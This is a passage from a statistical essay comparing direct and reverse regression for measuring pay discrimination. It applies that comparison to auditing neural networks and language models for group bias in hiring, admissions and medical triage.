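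His reading also depends on what counts as discrimination. Qualification lies on a causal path from sex to salary, and analysts normally avoid holding such a variable fixed because doing so removes part of the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why discrimination cases are different, using the example of a Black job candidate who was denied earlier opportunities to develop relevant skills because of her race. Whether this employer discriminated depends on whether she would have been more likely to get the job had she been white with the same qualifications she has now. Her qualifications are held fixed because this employer did not cause the earlier injustice. Hull notes that controlling for productivity may capture only a narrow definition of discrimination.

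Conway and Roberts could accept all of this and still reject the diagram, because they objected that employers see qualifications missing from the data. *Wage discrimination*, an article that argues for reverse regression, also treats the choice of method as a choice of assumptions about how wages are determined and what their unexplained part represents.

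## Which sources of error make each regression right

Goldberger compared direct and reverse regression using hypothetical employers. For each employer, he wrote equations for how it sets pay, including the true premium alpha, and derived the estimate each regression would give with unlimited data. Any gap between an estimate and alpha therefore comes from the method, not from a small sample.

In all of his cases the employer pays for productivity, men are more productive on average, and the analyst's record of qualifications matches productivity only imperfectly. Which regression is right depends on why the match is imperfect.

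### When the record contains errors

Advocates of reverse regression usually reasoned from a single qualification that the analyst observes with error. Suppose a bank pays for a skill that it can judge exactly, while the analyst has only a test result, which reflects both skill and luck on the day:

y = beta x* + alpha z + v

x = x* + e

The term x* is the true qualification (skill), and beta is what the bank pays for each unit of it. The term v is the part of salary unrelated to skill or sex, and e is the error in the test. Both average zero for men and for women. Men's average skill is higher by mu, so their average salary is higher by alpha + beta mu.

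To estimate the premium, direct regression subtracts the part of this salary lead that test results explain. Within each sex, some of the variation in test results is luck. If k is the share that reflects skill, an extra point on the test goes with only k extra points of skill, and so with k beta extra pay. Direct regression therefore subtracts k beta mu, although skill accounts for beta mu. What remains is too high:

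a = alpha + (1 − k) beta mu

This is the same effect as with fathers and sons. If a man and a woman have the same test result, each one's true skill is probably a little closer to the average for their own sex. Men's average is higher, so the man is probably more skilled. A bank that pays only for skill will tend to pay him more, and the difference shows up as a premium in direct regression.

In reverse regression the test result becomes the outcome. Errors in an outcome add scatter but don't change the slope, so e does no harm. But salary is now a predictor, and v distorts it just as luck distorted the test. Let pi be the share of the within-sex variance in salary that comes from skill:

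pi = beta² var(x*) / (beta² var(x*) + var(v))

The slope of test results on salary is their covariance, beta var(x*), divided by the variance of salary. That makes c equal to pi/beta. The group coefficient is men's lead in qualification minus this slope times their lead in salary:

d = mu − (pi/beta)(alpha + beta mu) = (1 − pi) mu − (pi/beta) alpha

Dividing by −c gives the implied premium:

a* = alpha − ((1 − pi)/pi) beta mu

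The reverse regression estimate is too low unless pi is 1, which requires v, the random component of salary, to be zero for everyone. So in this model the true premium lies between the two estimates.

The data don't show where between the estimates the truth lies. They reveal the within-sex correlation r between qualification and salary, and r² equals k times pi, but many pairs of k and pi have the same product. Take the earlier worked case in which men lead by half a standard deviation on both variables and r is 0.6. The direct estimate is 0.2 and the reverse estimate is −0.33, whichever of these rows is true:

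| Where the noise is | k | pi | True premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in the qualification record | 0.36 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Equally in both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All in salary | 1 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

In the middle row, the employer pays no premium but looks biased towards men in one regression and towards women in the other.

*Wage discrimination*, the article that defends reverse regression, argues that the method is more likely to be right if qualifications contain larger measurement errors than wages. The formulas set a slightly stricter condition, because the qualification record has to be noisier than salary by some margin. With k at 0.6, the reverse estimate is closer to the truth than the direct one only if pi is above about 0.71.

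### Do employers add chance to pay?

The strong form of the argument for reverse regression needs v to be zero, and Goldberger found the reasons for this assumption "rather casual". Roberts had taken it for granted in a numerical example, which Kamalich and Polachek then reproduced. The statistician Arthur Dempster did give a reason in a 1982 report that Goldberger quotes. He was "somewhat skeptical about the existence of a chance mechanism" by which an employer would add a random amount to its best assessment of someone's productivity.

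v can arise even if employers don't set pay at random. If two equally good people joined a bank in different years, or one of them had an outside offer when negotiating, their salaries could differ for reasons unrelated to merit or sex. If v makes up only a quarter of the within-sex variance in salary, pi is 0.75, and the reverse estimate is too low by a third of what men's lead in merit is worth.

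### When the record is incomplete

Reverse regression can also fail when v is zero, because the analyst's record might be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the bank's files show years of schooling correctly, and the bank also interviews every applicant. The analyst sees the schooling but not the interview results. Productivity is now beta x + e, where e is what the bank learned from the interview, and salary is

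y = beta x + alpha z + e + v

Suppose also that interview results are unrelated to schooling and that men and women do equally well in interviews on average. Then pay rises by beta with each extra year of schooling, direct regression subtracts the full beta mu, and a equals alpha.

The reverse estimate has the same formula as before, except that the interview results now count as noise in salary:

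pi = beta² var(x) / (beta² var(x) + var(e) + var(v))

Even if salary follows exactly from the bank's assessment and the person's sex (v = 0), pi no longer equals 1, so reverse regression understates the premium. Its estimate is still a lower bound on the premium, but Goldberger pointed out that so is any other number below alpha.

In the worked case, if we assume that chance plays no part in salaries, the true premium is −0.33 if the record contains errors and 0.2 if it is incomplete. The analyst would see the same averages, spreads and correlation in either case.

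Much of the literature had overlooked this distinction and assumed that any imperfect record makes the direct estimate too high, which is true in only one of the two models. The error depends on whether men and women with the same recorded qualification are equally productive on average, not on whether we write qualification as a function of productivity or the other way round. They are equally productive if the record only leaves out the interviews, but not if it is a noisy measure of something on which men score higher on average. Weisberg and Tomberlin (1983) had also listed proxies for productivity and measurement error among the issues causing confusion in discrimination cases.

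Williams draws the conclusion that neither regression is more correct in advance of knowing how the data arose.

### Several qualifications

Real studies use more than one qualification, and Goldberger built three models for that situation. In all three he set v to zero, which favours reverse regression. They differ in how the recorded qualifications relate to productivity:

- With multiple causes, the qualifications are accurate but incomplete ingredients of productivity.
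- With multiple indicators, each qualification is a noisy reflection of productivity as a whole, like several tests of one ability.
- With errors in each qualification, productivity has several true ingredients and the analyst has a noisy record of each.

He gave each model a numerical example with two qualifications and a true premium of 1.

| Estimated premium | Multiple causes | Multiple indicators | Errors in each qualification |
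| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct regression | 1 | 10/7 | 7/3 |
| Reverse, first qualification only | −3 | 1 | 5/2 |
| Reverse, second qualification only | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Reverse, combined index | −3/2 | 1 | 14/11 |

In the multiple-causes example, men lead by 3 on one qualification and 2 on the other, and each unit is worth one unit of salary. A premium of 1 brings their salary lead to 6. Direct regression subtracts the 5 that comes from qualifications and correctly leaves 1. Reverse regression predicts qualifications from salary. Within each sex, the qualification index accounts for two thirds of the variance in salary, so a salary lead of 6 predicts an index lead of 4. Men's actual lead is 5, so they look overqualified for their salary by 1, which converts to an estimated premium of −3/2 in salary units.

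The multiple-indicators example is the one where reverse regression succeeds. Men's productivity is higher by 6 and their salary by 7, so the true premium is 1. The first indicator rises by half a unit for each unit of productivity, which puts men ahead by 3. A salary lead of 7 predicts an indicator lead of 3.5, and dividing the shortfall of 0.5 by the slope of 0.5 gives 1. The second indicator rises by a third of a unit, and the same steps give 1 again. Direct regression uses both indicators together, but their noise means it captures only 13/14 of men's lead in productivity and adds the rest to the premium.

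In the last example the employer adds up two true qualifications, on which men lead by 1 and 2. The direct estimate is too high because errors in the records hide part of that lead. (It would always be too high if neither the true qualifications nor the errors were correlated with each other, but with correlated qualifications the bias can go either way.)

The reverse estimate from the combined index is also too high, at about 1.27. Within each sex, pay differs mainly because of the first qualification, which varies twice as much as the second. Men's lead over women is mainly in the second, which the index weights less because it is recorded less reliably. The index therefore captures less of the difference in merit between the sexes than of the differences within each sex, and men look less qualified than their pay would predict.

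This was a particular problem for Kamalich and Polachek because they justified reverse regression with a model of this kind. They also recommended a fuller version that predicts each qualification from salary, sex and the other qualifications. That version gives premiums of 7/4 and 0 in the same example.

### Do the estimates bracket the truth?

Abowd, Abowd and Killingsworth suggested that direct and reverse regression at least give an upper and a lower bound on discrimination. This is true with a single error-prone qualification, but not in general, because in the example with errors in each qualification, the direct estimate and the index-based reverse estimate are both above 1.

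The two regressions can give the same answer about who is favoured and both be wrong. Suppose the true premium in that example were −0.2 instead of 1, so that the employer slightly favoured women. Both estimates would fall by 1.2, to about 1.13 and 0.07. Because both are still positive, they would wrongly indicate that the employer favours men.

A different set of regressions can provide valid bounds. Leamer and Klepper (1984), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, assumed that the measurement errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. They considered every regression that takes one of the variables as the outcome and the rest as predictors. If each coefficient has the same sign in all of these regressions, the true coefficients must lie in the convex hull of the estimates (the set of all their weighted averages). Otherwise, the data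 provide no bounds.

We can apply this to the example with errors in each qualification. The analyst knows everyone's sex exactly, so only the two qualifications and salary need to be used as outcomes. When each of the three regressions is solved for salary, both qualifications have positive weights, so the condition holds. The estimated premiums are 7/3, 7/4 and 0, a range that includes the true value of 1. The fuller regressions that Kamalich and Polachek recommended are therefore useful for bounding the premium, even though each one gives the wrong answer. But the bounds are wide, and here they don't establish that the premium is above zero.

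For yes-or-no decisions such as loans, agreement between two tests is reliable under a certain condition. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) studied a benchmark test, which compares how often each group gets loans, and an outcome test, which compares how often each group's borrowers repay them. The outcome test resembles reverse regression because it compares merit among people who received the same decision. Gaebler and Goel assume that the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above a threshold, and that discrimination means using a higher threshold for one group.

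Gaebler and Goel's condition is that as the estimated chance of repaying rises, the share of applicants who belong to a given group either only rises or only falls. They proved that at least one of the tests must then point the right way, so if both point the same way, both are right. They found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, bar exams, reoffending and police searches.

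They also constructed a case where it fails. The lender requires the same 50% estimated chance of repayment from everyone, but lends to 38% of one group and 50% of the other, and borrowers from the first group repay more often (67% against 62%). Both tests indicate discrimination against the first group, although there is none. The estimated chances vary more in that group, so the lender can more easily tell good risks from bad ones.

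### Testing the case for reverse regression

The multiple-indicator model is the only one Goldberger found in which reverse regression gives the right premium. He tested it by checking whether the separate reverse regressions, one for each qualification, all give the same premium. Green and Ferber later did the same check with faculty salaries. The premiums match only if men's lead on each qualification is proportional to that qualification's covariance with salary within each sex.

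The test produces a chi-squared statistic, which increases as the separate estimates move further from a common value, allowing for sampling error. The Chicago bank data have six qualifications, which must satisfy five equalities, so the statistic has 5 degrees of freedom. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics has three qualifications, so its statistic has 2 degrees of freedom.

| | Separate estimates of the log salary premium | Chi-squared | Exceeded 5% of the time by chance |
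| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank, men over women | 0.21, −1.06, −0.10, 0.36, −1.07, 1.54 | 6.8 | 11.1 |
| Panel, men over women | 0.50, −0.26, −0.95 | 172 | 6.0 |
| Panel, white over black workers | −0.79, 0.14, 0.31 | 122 | 6.0 |

The panel data clearly reject the model. Within each sex, better-paid people had more education, tenure and experience. If all three simply reflected productivity, and men were more productive, men should have had more of all three. They had more tenure and experience but a third of a year less education. White workers likewise had more education and tenure than black workers but slightly less experience. Goldberger had to reconstruct some of these figures from rounded numbers and called the results tentative, but rounding is unlikely to explain statistics of this size. He wrote that, by conventional standards, Kamalich and Polachek's reverse regressions were "useless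 as assessments of salary discrimination".

The test does not reject the model for the bank's data, since a statistic of at least 6.8 would occur about a quarter of the time if the model were true. If we impose a common premium, the best estimate is 0.020, close to the 0.031 from Conway and Roberts's combined index. But this is weak support, because with only 37 women in the sample, the test could not distinguish even very different estimates from a single common value. The lowest of the six estimates implies that the bank paid men about a third of what equally qualified women earned, and the highest implies that it paid men more than four times as much as those women.

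Passing the test would not be enough to justify the reverse estimate, because the test can't detect a random component in salary. If we add one to the multiple-indicators example, with a third of the variance of productivity, every reverse regression implies the same premium, −1, while the true premium is still 1 and the direct estimate stays at 10/7. The test checks whether the qualifications all reflect one thing, but an analyst who uses the reverse estimate also has to assume that salary follows that thing exactly.

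The test also bears on how to combine qualifications into an index. Hersch and Stone (1985), in *"New and Improved" Estimates of Qualification Discrimination*, objected that Conway and Roberts took their weights from the direct regression, which compares people with equal qualifications, even though the aim was to compare people with equal wages. They instead used canonical correlation, which here finds the weights that maximize the index's correlation with a combination of wage and sex. If the multiple-indicators model were true, the choice of weights would hardly matter, because every qualification would imply the same premium.

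The weights may matter a lot in practice. Hersch and Stone analysed the 1980 wave of the panel survey, separating blue-collar from white-collar workers and black from white workers. In all four groups, men earned at least 31% more than equally qualified women, but men also looked more qualified than women on the same wage. For white blue-collar workers, this second comparison implied a premium of −0.32 for men, whereas Goldberger's index had given +0.26 for the 1976 wave. The two analyses also differ in their samples and control variables, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

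I would be wary of reading the 1980 result as evidence that employers held men to a higher standard.

The method favours qualifications on which the sexes differ, since sex is one of the variables the index has to correlate with. The index also counted holding a job as a foreman or skilled craftsman as a qualification, and 52% of the white blue-collar men held such a job, compared with 6% of the women. Under Hersch and Stone's weights, this difference accounts for more than half of men's lead on the index. An employer who preferred men for those jobs would make its male employees look overqualified.

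### Unseen merit that differs by group

Goldberger set aside both the ethical argument and the case that worried Roberts most, in which men have more unrecorded merit, on average, than women with the same recorded qualifications. He noted only that one can easily write down a general model of this kind in which neither regression is appropriate.

To see why, go back to the bank that interviews its applicants, and suppose that men do better in the interviews than women with the same schooling. Call the salary value of this lead delta. The two estimates become

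a = alpha + delta

a* = alpha + delta − ((1 − pi)/pi) beta mu

Alpha and delta appear only as a sum, so no amount of data on salary, schooling and sex can separate them. A direct estimate of 0.2 could reflect a premium of 0.2, or it could reflect equal treatment if men interview better. Hull comments that "everything goes out the window" if men and women differ in unobserved productivity.

*Wage discrimination* argues that unseen differences tend to favour the group with the better observed qualifications, and counts this as a reason to prefer reverse regression. Such differences would make the direct estimate too high, but the reverse estimate is right only if delta equals ((1 − pi)/pi) beta mu. The article's recipe for the reverse estimate shows how large this value of delta can be. The analyst divides the part of the pay gap that qualifications explain by R², the share of the variation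 in salary that they explain.

For the Chicago bank, qualifications explain 0.054 of men's log salary lead of 0.203, and the relevant R², within each sex, is 0.316. Dividing 0.054 by 0.316 gives 0.171, which leaves a premium of about 0.03. That premium is right only if men's unrecorded advantages were worth about 0.117, more than twice as much as their lead on all six recorded qualifications. Someone who knew how the bank assessed its staff might be able to say whether that is plausible, and Dempster thought every estimate of discrimination needs this kind of outside knowledge.

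## What counts as the salary and the qualification in a model audit

A pay study takes salaries from the payroll and qualifications from personnel files. Someone auditing a neural network first has to decide what counts as the salary and what counts as the qualification, and there are two natural arrangements. In the first, the network takes the employer's place, so its score is the salary and a label from outside the network, such as a teacher's grade for the same essay, is the qualification. In the second, the analyst studies real salaries and uses the network's representation of each person's career to measure qualification.

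### The score as the salary

Many models compute the score as a weighted sum of activations, y = w·h, where w holds one weight per activation. This lets an auditor trace the direct coefficient back into the network. Suppose the auditor predicts every activation from qualification and group:

E(h | x, z) = ux + gz

Here u and g also hold one number per activation, and g is the gap between the groups' average representations at equal qualification. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

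E(y | x, z) = w·E(h | x, z) = (w·u)x + (w·g)z

The direct coefficient, a = w·g, is the coefficient on z. Each activation contributes its gap times its weight. Large gaps add nothing to a if the score gives those activations no weight or if their contributions cancel.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proves a closely related identity for edited applications. If an auditor rewrites applications to look male or female, the average change in a linear model's score equals the average shift in the representation times the model's weights.

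The identity holds only if the score is a weighted sum. Some reward models rescale the activations just before summing them, in which case h must refer to the rescaled activations. If a model writes its rating out as text, the identity applies at most to the internal numbers the model uses to pick the next word.

Reverse regression has no such breakdown. It uses the score as a predictor, so its slope depends on the score's variance, which includes the product of every pair of activation weights. Suppose qualification has a variance of 1 within each group, and men average 0.5 higher than women. The first activation equals qualification plus noise of variance 1. The second averages 2 for men and 0 for women regardless of qualification, also with noise of variance 1. The score is the first activation plus a tenth of the second.

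| What the score includes | Direct coefficient a | Reverse coefficient d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First activation only | 0 | 0.25 |
| A tenth of the second only | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Only the direct coefficients add up. An auditor who finds a direct gap of 0.2 can therefore say that all of it comes through the second activation, but can't divide up the reverse gap of 0.15 in the same way.

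### Two different swaps

An auditor who looks inside a network can predict the representation from the group or the group from the representation. This choice affects the hypothesis under test much less than the choice between direct and reverse regression does, though the two choices look similar.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from a representation, proves that the groups have the same average representation if and only if every activation has zero covariance with group. Covariance is symmetric, so this condition is the same whichever variable the auditor treats as the outcome. If the encoding regression shows no relationship between group and the activations, a linear decoding regression shows none either.

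The same holds with qualification held fixed. Let z′ and h′ be the residuals from linearly regressing z and each activation on x. The encoding coefficient is then cov(h′, z′)/var(z′), and the decoding weights are var(h′)⁻¹cov(h′, z′). Both are zero exactly when the covariance is zero, so both regressions test the hypothesis that group and representation have no linear association at equal qualification. When the covariance isn't zero, the two regressions can give very different numbers.

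Swapping x and y changes what the auditor holds fixed, and therefore which hypothesis is tested. If x and y are imperfectly correlated and the groups differ on average, the group coefficient can be zero in at most one of the direct and reverse regressions.

The audit's result also depends on whether the auditor holds qualification fixed. The overall gap between the groups' average representations is g + u m_x, where g is the gap at equal qualification and u m_x is the part due to men's lead in qualification. When men are better qualified and the representation tracks qualification, an overall gap of zero means that g = −u m_x. The groups' representations then differ at equal qualification, and women outscore equally qualified men by (w·u)m_x.

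*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a yes-or-no label is associated with group, a representation that still carries a linear signal about the label can't have equal group averages both overall and within each label.

The medical example from He and colleagues uses 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and a chest tube as the attribute to hide. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After He and colleagues used the method from *LEACE* to remove the overall difference between the two groups of images, an attacker could still detect tubes among images with the same diagnosis. A linear probe's failure to recover group from the whole data set is therefore poor evidence that a model treats equally qualified people alike.

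### Exact outputs and inexact merit

The strict case for reverse regression assumes that merit and group completely determine pay. Critics doubted that this was true of employers, but it seems to be true of a network, because the score is an exact function of the representation.

The assumption, however, concerns merit, not activations. A model that grades essays may respond to length, layout or phrasing. These features are all in h but not in the auditor's x, so their influence on the score affects the regressions just as random pay would. In the example with two activations, the activations fully determine the score, yet qualification accounts for only about half of its variance within each group. If x in that example is true merit, the true premium is 0.2. Direct regression recovers this value, while reverse regression implies a premium of about −0.3.

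*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much irrelevant wording can matter. Using 919 medical exam questions, the researchers found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased a sentence.

Reverse regression would be right if the network scored people on one underlying quality, plus any group premium, and the auditor's label were a noisy measure of that same quality. Some audits may come close to this, such as when x is a single hurried human grade and the model's score tracks quality much more reliably. Most of the noise is then in x, and the reverse estimate may be closer to the truth than the direct one. The auditor needs evidence about the label and the model to support this, because the network's exact arithmetic doesn't show that its score measures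 quality accurately.

Using h, which the network itself used, as the qualification doesn't solve the problem either. Since y = w·h, h fully determines the score, so the coefficient on group in the direct regression is zero whatever the network does. The index of qualifications built from that regression is the score itself, so the reverse coefficient is also zero. An auditor who used h would therefore clear a network that simply added ten points for men.

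### Identical files under different names

Many audits of language models avoid measuring qualification by giving a model the same file under different names. Both groups in the test then have the same qualifications, so m_x is zero and the two regressions can't conflict.

The design also handles unrecorded merit better for models than for human employers. An employer might learn something in an interview that is not in the file, whereas the model receives only the file and the instructions.

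In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this design on fourteen models, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

General sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain the GPT-3.5 result. The model made different decisions for the two names in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Sensitivity unrelated to race should have split these pairs about evenly.

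Even when résumés are matched, the auditor has to decide what counts as a qualification. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But the versions also differed in descriptive wording. For example, the man might be called a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager".

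An employer could argue that those phrases describe different skills. Keita and colleagues therefore gave both versions of 300 résumés the same description, so that only the name, title and pronouns differed. The male header still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of the four when they were told to act as a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

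Matching removes the conflict between the two regressions from the test set, but real applicants aren't matched. Suppose names have no effect on a model's scores, and its direct coefficient among real applicants is also zero. If men are better qualified on average, they will still be more qualified than women with the same score. The model passes the matched test, but someone who runs the reverse regression on its actual decisions can still report that men needed better qualifications to get the same score.

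In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) looked at the same 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas both ways. GPT-3.5 gave its top rating more often to women than to men and more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones, although the estimates were imprecise. Those groups might have been better qualified, so the raw gaps weren't enough to establish bias.

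When Gaebler and colleagues swapped names, pronouns and similar details, the eight models they tested generally rated female and minority versions moderately higher. Yet removing these details from the real files had little effect on the raw gaps. Most of what separated the groups' ratings in the real pool must have come from the rest of the file, where a name swap can't say whether it reflects merit. (Other software could also still predict race and gender quite accurately from the redacted files.)

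Another approach is to build artificial applicants who differ as real ones do. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés from US population statistics, keeping the links between gender, race, education and experience. They divided each gap in a model's scores into a part that runs through education and experience, a part that runs through name and address, and a direct remainder. In 6 of 120 cases, the direct remainder offset the other parts, leaving a total gap close to zero, so a comparison of average scores would have missed both.

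The direct remainder is harder to interpret. It was clearly nonzero in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé didn't state or show the applicant's gender or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that models infer these from names or education. But the calculation is meant to hold names and education fixed, and a model can respond only to what is in the résumé. The remainder may come from detail lost when the analysis grouped variables with many categories. If so, this is another case where the auditor's variables are less detailed than the information the network used.

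### The representation as the qualification

In the other arrangement, the employer is human and the network supplies a better measure of the qualification, x. Pay studies usually summarize a career in a few numbers, such as years of experience, because a survey has far too few people to estimate the value of every possible sequence of jobs. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) instead uses CAREER, a network that learned to represent careers by predicting the next job in about 24 million résumés. The paper adapts CAREER to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics for 1990 to 2019 and compares women's wages with those of men whose careers have the same representation.

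| What the comparison holds fixed | Women's wages as a share of men's |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 77.5% |
| Standard summaries of education, experience and job | 88.6% |
| The same summaries plus represented job history | 90.4% to 93.4% |

The range in the last row comes from three ways of adapting the network, whose results differ by up to three points. That difference equals much of the improvement over the standard summaries.

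A representation is shorter than the history it represents, so it leaves out some information. This biases the direct estimate, as any missing qualification would, if the missing information affects pay and differs between men and women with the same representation. Vafa and colleagues derive the size of the bias without assuming linear relationships. In their formula, the bias is the average product of two errors: the error in predicting wages from the representation instead of the full history, and the corresponding error in the odds that the person is a woman.

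They found, for example, that managers who had previously been computer scientists or engineering technicians were 83% male and earned more than other managers. An audit using a representation that recorded only "manager" would compare these men with women who had come from other jobs, and would count the extra pay for a technical background as a premium for being male.

A network trained to predict wages accurately can still lose a detail that adds little to its accuracy, even if that detail differs greatly between men and women. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained some versions to predict gender as well as wages. In simulations where they knew the true gap, all three of their adapted methods estimated it better than ordinary training did.

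Here the representation should keep whatever is related to both gender and pay, whereas some audits count a network as biased if gender is easy to recover from its representations. A representation that hid gender could exaggerate the premium. But if gender could be predicted perfectly from careers, there would be no men and women with the same history to compare, so Vafa and colleagues dropped people whose estimated probability of being a woman was below 1% or above 99%.

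A richer measure of qualification doesn't settle the dispute between direct and reverse regression either. One study, whose measure drew on 24 million résumés, reports only the direct comparison, but its figures allow a rough calculation of the reverse one. The version that puts women's adjusted wages at 90.4% of men's explains about 0.154 of men's log wage lead of 0.255, and predicts wages with an R² of 0.503. Dividing 0.154 by 0.503 gives 0.306, which is more than the whole lead. The direct estimate is that men earn about 11% more than women with the same history, while the reverse estimate is that they earn about 5% less. The R² within each sex is probably a little lower, which would widen the disagreement. Which estimate is right depends on why about half of the variation in wages is unexplained.

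### Representations trained on biased labels

So far the outside label has been a fair measure of merit, but such labels often come from people who may be biased. Isley and colleagues studied how this bias passes into a model, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth, then biased them by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting b from women's, with b between 0 and 2.5.

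They trained a linear model on the corrupted scores, using text embeddings (general-purpose representations of documents) of the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts. To measure its bias, they rewrote each application to look male or female and compared the predictions. For a model that predicts the corrupted scores as well as its representation allows, they prove that

bias = baseline bias + (label advantage × gender shift)

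Each of the three terms has a separate source:

- The baseline bias is what the model would show if it had learned from the true scores.
- The label advantage is how much more the corruption added to men's scores than to women's, here 2b.
- The gender shift is how much the rewriting changes the probability that an applicant is male, as judged from the representation.

The gender shift was 0.91, so the model passed on about nine tenths of any bias in the labels. The baseline was −0.64 ± 0.56 points, a slight bias against men. At b = 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points for the same application. When the model chose the top fifth of applicants at that setting, it admitted almost no women.

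The model had a baseline bias even though it was trained on true scores. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some real merit that was more common among women, so the model used signs of gender to compensate. The wage study had the same kind of omission, but here the model builds it into its scores.

As a remedy, they replaced the embeddings with 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, and used a language model to extract them from each application. A classifier could recover gender almost perfectly from the embeddings, with an AUC of 99.6% (chance is 50%), but its AUC was only 61.7% with the rubric features. Models trained on the rubric features showed virtually no bias in the rewriting test at any b, and admitted classes with higher true scores.

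The rubric can also serve as the qualification, x, in an audit of the admissions officers. With the rubric's features held fixed, men's original scores were only 0.17 points higher than women's (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). The result of this direct regression depends on whether the rubric contains the right features, and the officers being audited helped choose them.

Labels can do damage that the rewriting test doesn't detect. Isley and colleagues also simulated labels that gave too much credit for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which were held mostly by men. The rubric models still treated male and female versions of the same file alike, but they learned to overvalue those degrees, and the quality of the admitted class fell.

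### How much weight a field deserves

The overvalued degrees are a problem for any choice of x. If the auditor counts a degree as a qualification, direct regression treats the model's entire reward for it as justified. If the auditor leaves it out, the group coefficient can include any reward for the degree, even the justified part.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, handled this by simulating patients, so they knew how well each field predicted medical risk. A language model saw two patients and chose which to treat first. Some fields always predicted risk. Others, the proxies, varied with a group that the prompt never mentioned, and Wu and Xiao set how well the proxies predicted risk. They measured reliance on the proxies as the change in the model's probability of choosing a patient when that patient's proxy values were switched to those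 of the other group.

They compared this with the reliance of an ordinary Bayesian linear regression that had learned from the same eighty labelled examples as the language model. When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance was zero. The language models' reliance was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies informative in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. The language models hardly adjusted, with the first three adding an average of 0.05 points for each point the regression added. GPT-5.6 Terra added 0.28 in a repeated measurement. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were uninformative and 21 when the regression's was 23. An audit that measured only the effect of switching the fields would give nearly the same result in both cases,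 although DeepSeek's reliance was almost all unwarranted in the first and about right in the second.

Part of the excess came from how the fields were labelled. When the experimenters labelled the same uninformative categories "level 1" to "level 4" instead of using arbitrary two-letter codes, reliance was higher by 10.1 points for Sonnet, 16.7 for Qwen and 5.3 for GPT. DeepSeek's difference was similar to GPT's but could have been chance. A model that treats a higher level as greater need will favour whichever group tends to have higher levels, even if it does not represent the group at all.

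The results were less uniform with real hospital records. Switching patients' insurers and admission sources to values typical of the other racial group moved Sonnet's choices by only about 0.2 points on average. But when the researchers made the insurer predictive of the outcome and changed it from Blue Cross to Medicaid, Sonnet's choices moved by 40.3 points, compared with the 10.4 points justified under the outcome rule.

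Few auditors outside a simulation know the outcome rule. If they have real outcomes, they can fit a statistical model to them and use its prediction as x, so that each field is weighted by how much it helps predict the outcome. If the recorded outcomes are biased, x will be biased too, as it was with the corrupted admissions scores.

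## Equal scores for equal merit, or equal merit behind equal scores

Direct and reverse regression rest on two standards that researchers in algorithmic fairness call separation and sufficiency. A score satisfies separation if it is independent of group among people with the same merit. It satisfies sufficiency if merit is independent of group among people with the same score. Merit can be a qualification that someone already has or a later outcome, such as repaying a loan.

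Direct regression checks whether separation holds on average, because its group coefficient a is the average score gap between groups at equal merit. In reverse regression, the group coefficient d is the average merit gap at equal scores, so it checks whether sufficiency holds on average.

### What averages leave out

Independence requires more than equal averages. Suppose women with a certain qualification all score 5, while men with the same qualification score 2 or 8 with equal probability. The averages match, but if the pass mark is 7, half of the men pass and none of the women do.

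A zero coefficient doesn't guarantee equal average scores at every level of merit. If a model underrates highly qualified women and overrates less qualified ones, the two errors can cancel in a regression with a single coefficient for group. An auditor can check for this by letting the gap between groups vary with qualification. If merit and score are jointly normal within each group, with the same spreads and correlation, a zero coefficient does imply that score is independent of group given merit.

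Both criteria also apply to a whole representation. Separation then means that among people of equal merit, the activations carry no information about group, so no probe of any kind could recover it. Any score that a network computes from such a representation alone also satisfies separation. The weaker version of separation, which concerns only averages, requires each activation to have the same average for both groups at equal merit.

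Sufficiency for a representation means that once we know the model's activations for a person, learning the person's group doesn't help us predict their merit. This is much easier to satisfy, because it holds automatically when the activations already reveal the group perfectly. The admissions embeddings that Isley and colleagues studied came close to this, since a classifier could recover gender from them almost perfectly.

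A score computed from a sufficient representation can still violate sufficiency, for instance if it adds ten points for men. But if the score is the best prediction of merit from that representation, people with the same score have the same average merit in both groups. Training a network to predict merit accurately therefore pushes its scores towards sufficiency. If the groups differ in average merit and prediction is imperfect, sufficient scores will differ on average between equally deserving people in the two groups.

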